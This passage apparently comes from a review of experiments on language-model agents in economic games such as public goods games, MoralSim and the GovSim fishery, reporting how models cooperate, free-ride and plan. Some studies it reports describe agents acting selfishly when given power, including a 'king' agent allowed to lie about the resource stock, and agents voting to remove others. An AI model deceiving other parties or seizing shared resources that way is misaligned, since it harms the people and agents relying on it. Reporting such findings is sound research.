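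Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, kept the ultimatum game recognisable but changed its payoffs. Responders received 40 points out of 100 if they rejected an offer, so a selfish responder should refuse anything lower. Twelve open models were given fixed offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one model, which was also the only one trained for reasoning, had an acceptance threshold that matched the new payoffs. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Another showed a clear threshold only after the payoffs changed, and it was at the usual human level.

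Guilt could explain some of these failures. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a responder with a guilt weight of 0.54 values the 40 points it gets from rejecting at only 18, and should accept some offers below 40. But no guilt weight below 1 can explain why some models' acceptance thresholds fall once rejecting earns them points. For those models, at least, the Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't consistently describe either the old choices or the new ones.

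A habit of fairness that a model learned from reading about experiments can affect its later choices as much as any other habit, if it extends to situations the model has not read about. The 2026 fits cast doubt on whether it does. Abels and colleagues varied the payoffs, starting wealth and partner's rule across 500 scenarios per game, which no remembered result could cover. Concern for the partner almost vanished in these games. The games also put more at stake for the model itself than many of the questions did, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

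## Language model agents in public goods games

Language models often contribute to a public good even when nobody has given them a prosocial motive. Some models from 2024 gave as much as people do, while others from the same year mostly kept their tokens. Contribution rates depend so heavily on the model and the prompt that a contribution alone is weak evidence of why the model made it.

A language model agent may contribute to the shared pool for at least three reasons. It may have a preference, meaning that its choices consistently favour certain outcomes, such as equal payoffs or a large total. If so, its contributions should change when the payoffs change. It may instead have learned a habit from text, such as splitting costs evenly because people usually do, and this habit should persist as long as the situation looks familiar. Or it may be responding to the wording of the prompt, such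 as the label "climate account" for the pool, in which case the effect should disappear when researchers describe the same game differently.

### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted an experiment in which people could choose whether to play under a system of punishments and rewards. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and put up to 20 tokens into that group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. In the sanctioning group, members then saw what everyone had given and could spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The other group did not have this stage. Agents couldn't communicate and were given no goal in the prompt.

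The researchers tested four ordinary models and three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. One of these, o3-mini, played at three levels of reasoning effort. The table also gives the human results from the original experiment.

| Player | Released | Mean contribution (of 20) | Joined sanctioning group | Gave 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
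|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2025 | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 2025 | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
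| o3-mini, low effort | 2025 | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models kept their contributions high or raised them over time. Contributions by o1-mini fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini alternated between giving and free-riding. Those last two played only one game each, while the others played five.

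If every agent contributes everything and nobody punishes, each earns 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. The paper describes the 20 sanctioning tokens as going only to members of the sanctioning group, which would be a reason to join, but the published payoffs are possible only if everyone received them. At high effort, o3-mini's contributions should have brought each agent 47.5 tokens, but the agents earned 37.0. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed the other 10.5, leaving the agents with less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

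The prompt named the public goods game, so a model could have drawn on descriptions of such experiments in its training data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the game's numbers and retold it as a story for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, so the exact wording probably didn't cause their behavior. These checks don't distinguish a preference from a habit, because either could persist when the numbers and wording change.

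### Giving without punishing

The overall pattern fits the prediction, based on the early guilt and envy estimates, that models give readily but seldom punish. Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people punished more than they rewarded.

But the Fehr–Schmidt formula behind that prediction doesn't explain the pattern. Gemma's published guilt weight, for example, is too low to make an agent contribute when all seven share a pool. The lack of punishment doesn't require low envy, either. Under the formula, a lone enforcer in a group of seven benefits from punishing only if it gives up less than a sixth of a token for each token it removes, however envious it is, and here it had to give up a third.

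Some of the giving may also have been self-interested. A full contribution costs an agent about 15 tokens when seven share the pool, and rewards from the other six could cover that. This possibility appears in one of Llama's explanations for giving everything.

Models do punish in some other games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave models a single chance to pay to punish someone who had refused to cooperate. GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 trials when it was the victim and in 98 when somebody else was. Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) always punished. A learned rule that wrongdoers deserve punishment could explain why GPT-4o punished more on behalf of others, which envy can't easily explain. The option to reward may also have affected what models did in the repeated game, since Li and Shirado's models could only punish or do nothing.

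Letting agents punish each other doesn't necessarily increase cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a repeated public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models (2024) from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a punishment stage had no effect on cooperation, and agents punished contributors as well.

### Does reasoning reduce cooperation?

The results for o1-mini and o1-preview are only weak evidence that reasoning makes models free-ride, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the non-reasoning models came from three developers. o3-mini, by contrast, contributed more when its reasoning effort was greater.

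Li and Shirado compared models from the same developer. Each model decided once whether to give its whole endowment to a four-player pool, which then doubled.

| Developer | Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (2024) | 96% | o1 (2024) | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2024) | 2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0% |
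| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 99% | Same model, extended thinking | 93% |

Contributions were lower with reasoning in every pair. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning best because it uses one model with reasoning on and off, while the other pairs also differ in training. It shows the smallest relative drop.

In another experiment, GPT-4o broke the decision into steps and worked through them before choosing. With 15 steps, it contributed in 33% of trials instead of 96%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one of its lists ended with a step about ensuring self-interest. So adding steps changed what the model read as well as how much it reasoned.

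Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. In groups with two of each, 57.5% of agents contributed at first, but the rate later fell below 50%. GPT-4o gave less over time, while o1 gave more. Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 averaged 740.

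Newer models vary widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano (2025) to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute about 38% of their endowment in public goods games.

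Cooperation trends within a developer's models also varied. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 (2026) cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 (2025).

The same model can behave very differently in two experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but at most 18.5% of the time in any round of Affonso's games, including the first, before the opponent had made a move. Affonso's games lasted several rounds, which should have encouraged cooperation. The difference most likely comes from how each experiment presented the game. Affonso used arbitrary letters for the options.

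The goal a model is told to pursue can also affect its choices more than reasoning does. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed models to maximise their own points. In one-shot dilemmas, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash (all 2025) almost always defected, and Gemini did so with and without reasoning. GPT-4o kept its endowment about 80% of the time in their three-player public goods game, although it had almost always contributed in Li and Shirado's game. It also reasoned step by step in *CoopEval*, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

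The same instruction didn't prevent cooperation when cooperating was in the models' own interest. The models achieved on average 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without any extra arrangements, 59% when they played repeatedly, and 80% when they could agree on binding payments to one another. These results show that the models can respond to incentives when they have an explicit goal, but not what they would value without one.

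### Moral duty against payoff

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, gave models a moral reason to cooperate. Their test, MoralSim, presents a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, either neutrally or within one of three stories. In the first story, business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their true earnings. In the second, rival companies decide whether to protect users' privacy, and in the third, they decide whether to make a cleaner product.

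In the main experiments, the other player was a script that either always cooperated or always defected. In half the set-ups, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. The prompts did not state a goal. The table gives the average cooperation rate across both games, counting partial contributions in proportion to their size.

| Model | Released | Neutral description | Moral story |
|---|---|---|---|
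| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 0% | 8% |

All nine models cooperated more in the stories, but none did so consistently. Reasoning doesn't explain the ranking, since o3-mini cooperated more than two models that ran without reasoning. Models cooperated less when they risked elimination, and less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game.

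A higher score isn't always better, because half the scripted partners always defected. A player that copied its partner's last move would score about 50%. To score 76%, GPT-4o mini must have kept cooperating with many defectors. Its payoff was only 24% of the way from the worst to the best it could have earned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to reciprocity, matching its partner's previous move about 76% of the time.

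The stories change the facts as well as the wording, since breaking a signed contract is a different act from keeping some tokens. Backmann and colleagues therefore tested wording separately by paraphrasing two of the prompts three times each. Cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, so these two models probably responded to the stories' content rather than their exact wording. This design can't be used to tell whether the models valued honesty or had learned from text what an honest business partner does.

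The models' choices were also not what one would expect from agents weighing moral harm. The majority cooperated most often in the contract story, where only the partner stood to lose, and least often in the privacy story, where the users would suffer. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models treat a partner better than a competitor.

Translating a prompt can have a larger effect than paraphrasing it. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large (all 2024) play a three-player public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Contributions generally rose with the pool's multiplier in both languages, as they should if the models respond to payoffs. But over the ten rounds, contributions usually fell faster in Vietnamese, even though the rules were identical. A stable preference shouldn't produce this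 difference unless the models understood the game less well in Vietnamese.

### Steady cooperators and new strangers

Partners can lead a model to contribute more without any change to its prompt or payoffs. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an increase lasts. Ten players repeatedly decided what share of their accumulated wealth to put into a pool, and they got back 0.3 units for each unit they contributed. In some groups, one or two players were scripts that always gave everything. The other players were copies of GPT-4.1 (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

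Without the scripts, contributions began at about 55% of wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Adding one steady cooperator almost stopped the decline, and adding two produced a slight rise. Each agent also predicted what the others would give. Relative to these predictions, agents in groups with two steady cooperators gave about 4 points less than agents in ordinary groups. They contributed more because the group was more generous, not because they had become more generous towards a given group.

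In an eleventh round, each agent played once with nine strangers, keeping only a written summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Overall, having played with steady cooperators did not significantly change how much agents gave. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave a lot, DeepSeek-V3 about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 very little. With one exception, GPT-4.1 gave more to the strangers after a game with two steady cooperators in which everyone could see individual contributions, but this was one significant result among many combinations, so it could be chance.

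Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a consistent reciprocator could behave the same way, matching generous partners and then having no reason to expect generosity from strangers. Ten rounds of play also leave a model's weights unchanged, so only the summary could have carried anything into the new game. The test does distinguish a model's response to its partners from its default behaviour towards strangers.

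A model can also give reciprocal answers when asked what it would contribute, without reciprocating in actual games. Teo told Qwen 2.5 32B how much others had contributed on average and asked for its own contribution. For each one-token increase in that average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who reciprocate. In ten-round games, though, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The 32B model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it didn't generally give less in a round it knew was the last.

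Teo attributes this to the models retrieving a typical response to a type of game and sticking to it. The models do have knowledge of such games to retrieve. In a two-player game in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), one player calls the task "a classic game theory scenario" and names it before choosing.

It's less clear which stage of training produces the habit. Teo found that instruction-tuned models contributed more in the first round than models with only pretraining. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in their longer games, where each model could see forty past rounds. Models could tend both to open generously and to continue whatever pattern is in the prompt, with the balance between the two depending on the training stage.

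Some newer models treat the last round differently. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, as would a player that cooperates only to keep others cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when it could gain nothing from a good reputation. This last-round cooperation rules out a purely strategic motive but is compatible with either a preference or a habit.

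### Paying when nothing is at stake

The clearest way to tell a preference from a habit is to let a model contribute when doing so benefits nobody. In October 2026, Huynh, Pham and colleagues did this with five commercial models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

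An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. Each player keeps 20 units if everyone contributes this share, and an expected (1 − p) × 40 if nobody contributes, where p is the risk. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when the risk is above 50%. At zero risk, any contribution is lost.

The table gives the average total contribution per player. In the original prompt, the pool is a "climate account" and the group "must" reach its target. The neutral version removes such language, and the prompts for the last three columns also state that only the player's own final payoff matters.

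| Model | Released | No risk, original | No risk, neutral | No risk, own payoff | 10% risk, own payoff | 90% risk, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2026 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2026 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

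With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as they did when there was something to lose. Neither selfishness nor altruism can explain this, because contributions at zero risk help nobody. Inequity aversion could explain it only with an implausibly high guilt weight, since a player would have to throw units away just to shrink its lead.

Moral language wasn't the main cause, since the neutral version changed little. Contributions also didn't fall when the researchers deleted two hints about an equal split. Stating the goal had a much larger effect and almost eliminated zero-risk contributions by Claude and Gemini. This pattern fits well with a habit of paying one's share when the goal is unclear. The models may also have assumed that their task was to reach the target, since every version of the prompt includes a target. Huynh and colleagues tested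 only one wording of the goal and no version with a group goal, so they can't tell whether the effect came from the goal being clear or from it being selfish.

Even with a stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contributions from low at 10% risk to a full share at 90%. Claude and Gemini contributed 20 units in both cases. At 10% risk, only a very risk-averse player would give up an expected 36 units for a certain 20. Under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the more profitable choice at each risk level when asked separately, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

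The models adapted somewhat to their partners. In games with scripted partners who gave the same amount every round, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Claude and Gemini nearly stopped contributing once the outcome was certain. Qwen and Grok kept contributing substantial amounts, which may partly reflect arithmetic errors, since the prompt didn't show the pool's total.

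Mixed groups revealed weaknesses that did not appear in games among identical copies. Whenever two players share a pool and some savings can survive, the one who contributes less earns more. Grok contributed too much, so it earned less than every other model it played with. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 10.5 units when the other five players were Grok.

Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, which left no surplus to cover a shortfall. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so the group could lose everything by falling 2 units short.

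## Language model agents sharing a renewable resource

Most public goods games start afresh each round, but with a renewable resource, overuse in one round leaves less for later rounds, so players need foresight as well as restraint. A group of language models that depletes its resource may be greedy, but it may also have miscalculated or failed to agree on how much each member takes.

### A month at the lake

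*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of them. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation announces the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

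The prompt includes a worked example of one month. The lake starts with 90 tons of fish, the five agents catch 30 in total, and the remaining 60 tons grow back to 100. From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, without shrinking the stock. Over 12 months that gives each agent 120 tons, whereas emptying the lake in the first month gives each agent 20 on average.

A single agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose four agents catch 10 tons each from a full lake and the fifth catches 20. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80. To refill the lake, the group must leave 50 tons the next month, so it can catch only 30, or 6 tons each. After two months the fifth agent has caught 6 tons more than if it had held back, and the others have each caught 4 tons less.

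The prompt tells each agent to optimise its own long-run income. Even a selfish agent should therefore avoid an early collapse of the resource, so GovSim is partly a test of planning.

Piatti and colleagues also presented the same game as a shared pasture and as a river that factories pollute. The table gives the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months, with five runs per story.

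| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4 turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen 110B | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Every other model, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, failed in every run. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better, but the differences between the stories are still informative. GPT-4 turbo always saved the lake and never the pasture, although the numbers in the two stories are identical. A stable concern for the group, or for its own income, should have carried over from the lake to the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because the agent has to keep track of two quantities, such as sheep and grass, instead of one.

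When the researchers removed conversation for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22%. The agents mostly talked to negotiate, and they usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. But they fish before they first talk, so conversation can't help a group that empties the lake in the first month.

### What if everyone did the same?

Piatti and colleagues then added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. They based this sentence on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. With this hint, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

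The hint also includes the sustainable catch, already calculated, so the improvement may have little to do with morality. GPT-4o's results in the fishery suggest this. Without the hint, its agents were too cautious and caught only 71 tons each out of a possible 120, but with it they caught 117. Knowing the sustainable catch could lead cautious agents to catch more, whereas an appeal to restraint should not. A cleaner test of the moral idea would be to ask agents to imagine everyone copying them and have them calculate the sustainable catch themselves.

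Other tests also suggest poor forecasting. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch also kept the resource alive longer. This correlation is weaker evidence than the hint, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both arithmetic and negotiation.

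Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per model and got the same successes and failures. Among the newer models they added, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) caught 119 tons per agent without any hint. GPT-4o mini (2024) depleted the lake in the first month without the hint and reached the maximum of 120 tons with it.

The GPT-4o mini agents each caught 20 tons of fish, a fifth of the lake's stock, and left none. Inequity aversion would not have prevented this, because their catches were equal. The agents needed to know how many fish to leave in the lake.

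But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where residents must remove the rubbish that piles up, and kept the mathematics the same. Of the eleven models they tried in both versions, three survived every run of the fishery and eight survived every run of the house. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues think the models may have learned from text that people share chores by rotation. They also suggest that models work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A familiar social habit seems to have made up for weak planning.

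### Newer models

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested eleven models in a similar game with four agents and a pool of 120 dollars. When all four agents had equal power, GPT-5 (2025), o3 (2025), Llama 3.3 70B (2024), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the pool from collapsing for all 12 rounds in every run. The reasoning model o4-mini (2025) did so in only 40% of its runs.

These scores aren't directly comparable with GovSim's, because Borah's agents also earn an equal share of whatever stays in the pool. An agent that takes 3 dollars more gains 1 point but immediately loses 0.75 points from its share of the pool. The temptation to take more is therefore much smaller than at GovSim's lake, where agents earn nothing from uncaught fish until later. This may be why GPT-4o mini, which emptied the lake in a month, had no trouble here.

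Some recent models still fail at a harder version of the fishery. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) required each of five agents to consume 7 units of fish per round and permanently removed any agent that couldn't cover this from its catch or savings. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-5.4 Mini (2026), played with a full-sized lake that could easily feed everyone. More than a quarter of the runs still ended early, and the group finished without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs.

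A fishery is also a standard textbook example of a commons, so models may partly reproduce the right answer from their training data. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, removed the payoff rules from the prompt for this reason. Their agents have to infer the effects of fishing from what happens to them and others. They can also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and vote on a shared norm. Models still differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation, so payoff rules in the prompt aren't the only source of differences between models.

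### Simple learners in the same lake

The GovSim fishery is one of the few games that both kinds of agent have played. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) trained learners even simpler than the small neural networks used in the gridworlds. Each learner keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for every possible catch at every stock level. It usually picks the catch with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes picks one at random to explore. The catches range from 0 to 50 tons in eight steps.

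Kant-Q learners update their tables only when all agents happen to choose the same catch. If s is the stock, a the common catch, r the reward and s′ the next stock, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − κ) · Q(s, a) + κ · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)).

Here κ is the size of the learning step, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the next catch a′. This is the standard rule for this type of learner, except that Kant-Q discards every month in which it caught more than the others. It therefore estimates only what would happen if everyone did the same, much as a language model is asked to do in the hint.

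| Learner | Agents | Months survived | Tons per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 5 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Team reward, 50% random choices | 5 | 12.0 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Team reward, 10% random choices | 5 | 12.0 | 113 | 0.70 |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 5 | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 5 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Team reward, 10% random choices | 200 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.74 |
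| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 200 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 |

Learners rewarded with their own payoff emptied the lake in the first month, just as small agents strip the Harvest orchard. Learners rewarded with the group's average catch kept fish in the lake and caught 113 tons each on average, but they divided the catch unequally. Their reward depended only on the total, so it gave them no incentive to share equally. Each Kant-Q agent caught the maximum of 120 tons.

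The team-reward learners that caught almost nothing had the same motive as those that caught 113 tons. The difference probably comes from how much they explored at random during training. A random catch averages about 21 tons, so five agents that choose at random half the time catch about 53 tons a month from exploration alone, more than a full lake can replace. Each agent then does best by learning to catch nothing when it isn't exploring. This policy is useless once training ends, despite the fully prosocial reward, because it is adapted to partners who fish at random and leaves nearly all the fish in the lake when they stop.

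Kant-Q's perfect score also depends on how the agents explore. In the successful version, all agents share a random seed during training, so they always make the same random choice and learn from every month. When five agents explore separately, the chance that they all try a catch none of them currently favours is (0.5/8)⁵, about one in a million. Their tables then hardly change, and the lake lasts only 5.4 months on average, counting the month it collapses. Shared exploration therefore makes the group learn almost like a single agent, which removes the dilemma in training.

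Bharadwaj and colleagues accept that their agents can be exploited. When a Kant-Q agent fishes alongside one that always overfishes, it gets no updates for any other catch, so its behaviour depends on the arbitrary starting values in its table. It cannot detect or punish the overfishing. The method also needs a symmetric game, because "everyone does the same" makes little sense when agents have different needs or powers.

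### Greedy newcomers and kings

Piatti and colleagues also added a selfish agent to GovSim, so that forecasting wasn't the only problem. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months before a newcomer joined, which was prompted to want money and not care whether any fish remained. Across the three stories, the share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 94 to 72 on a scale of 0 to 100. In some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, which is encouraging but also means that conversation could weaken the selfishness its prompt had given it.

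Borah gave one agent more power instead of a selfish goal. In the boss version, three workers choose first, and the boss sees what they took before taking up to 30 dollars. In the king version, the king can take everything that is left. In the last version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who reports the stock |
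|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As king, GPT-4o mini took 96% of what the peasants left and ended every game in the first round, which was bad for everyone, including itself. Selfishness brought on by power does not seem enough to explain this, because a selfish king should do better. Suppose the three peasants each take 15 dollars from a full pool, leaving 75. A king that takes all 75 earns 25 points and ends the game. If it takes only 15, it earns 5 points for those plus 15 for its share of the remaining 60, and the pool doubles back to 120, so it can earn 20 points in every round.

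In runs that lasted to the end, GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one. They may have been planning selfishly, which would look the same as goodwill until the final round, so a test that stopped a round earlier would have missed the difference.

Selfish strategies can also spread without anyone holding power. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, told three models to write either selfish or collective strategies for several dilemmas, including one over a renewable resource. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of someone earning more. In larger groups, most strategies ended up selfish and everyone did poorly.

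The rules of their resource game help explain why group size matters. A selfish player takes twice as much as a restrained one in every round. In a group of four that starts with a full stock, one selfish player reduces the next round's stock by about 16%. In a group of 64, the reduction is under 1%, so the damage barely affects the selfish player, who still earns twice as much as each restrained player. People copying whoever earns most would drop the restrained strategies, even if the models had written them well.

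### Agents that write their own rules

Rehm let the agents pass laws. After each harvest, they discuss the situation and may propose a rule as a short computer program, such as a catch limit, a payment to a poor member or the removal of a member. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the agents the effects. The agents then vote, and the program enforces any rule that wins a majority.

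With a full-sized lake, laws raised the share of groups that finished without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This gain is plausible but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank to 65 units, laws made no difference to this share. At 56 units, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

In the last case, a lake of 56 units can supply 28 per round. That is enough for four agents at 7 each, but five need 35, so someone must leave unless the group has savings. The agents proposed laws that removed a member but seldom passed them. Across all three lakes, about 17% of proposals had a preview that named the agent to be removed, and only 1.6% of those passed.

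The way the ballot presented a law strongly affected the vote. Rehm tested versions of one law that differed only in when its removal clause would take effect. When removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When removal would happen in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55% were. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. The agents therefore voted differently despite knowing much the same thing in both cases.

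Self-interest also affected how agents voted. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own removal law 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named Qwen. This self-interest isn't a fixed trait either, since adding one sentence to the prompt could raise approval of an agent's own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

Extended reasoning and a shared treasury of 100 units each raised survival on the smallest lake to 27.5%. Extended reasoning makes models free-ride in some public goods games, but here it led them to propose and pass more removals. With the treasury, agents almost stopped proposing removals and redistributed the savings, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. A designer who cares about every member would prefer the treasury for this reason, which the survival rate alone does not show.

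### When everyone makes the same choice

In several recent experiments, selfishness is unlikely to be the cause of failure. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, study copies of a model that act at the same time and can't talk to each other. When two copies must pick different targets, they reason identically, choose the same one and collide. They then revise their choices in the same way and collide again.

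Asking each agent to predict its partner doesn't solve this, because the agent is in effect predicting itself. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out from the scene how the group should divide the task, then take the part that matched its own public label. In GovSim, the total harvest was 207 with partner prediction and 400 with this method. Neither method changed the payoffs or added a moral appeal. But the new instructions ask agents to consider what the whole team needs, so they may have slightly changed the agents' goal as well as their coordination.

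Agents that reason identically can also leave a resource unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and two servers to choose from. The servers' capacity, unlike a fish stock, doesn't depend on past use. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, nine agents remained for the final round, when A could complete six jobs and B two.

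When nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) saw a record of a successful job on A, they all chose A. They completed six jobs and left B idle. Each had a 6 in 9 chance of success, but a lone agent switching to B would have been certain to succeed. Switching would have helped both that agent and the group, so making the agents more generous would not have addressed the problem.

The researchers gave each agent a number but no advice on how to use it. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (both 2026), groups whose members had different numbers completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same one. Agents with different numbers chose each server about as often overall as agents with the same number, but they did not all choose the same server at once.

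### Separate agents for separate users

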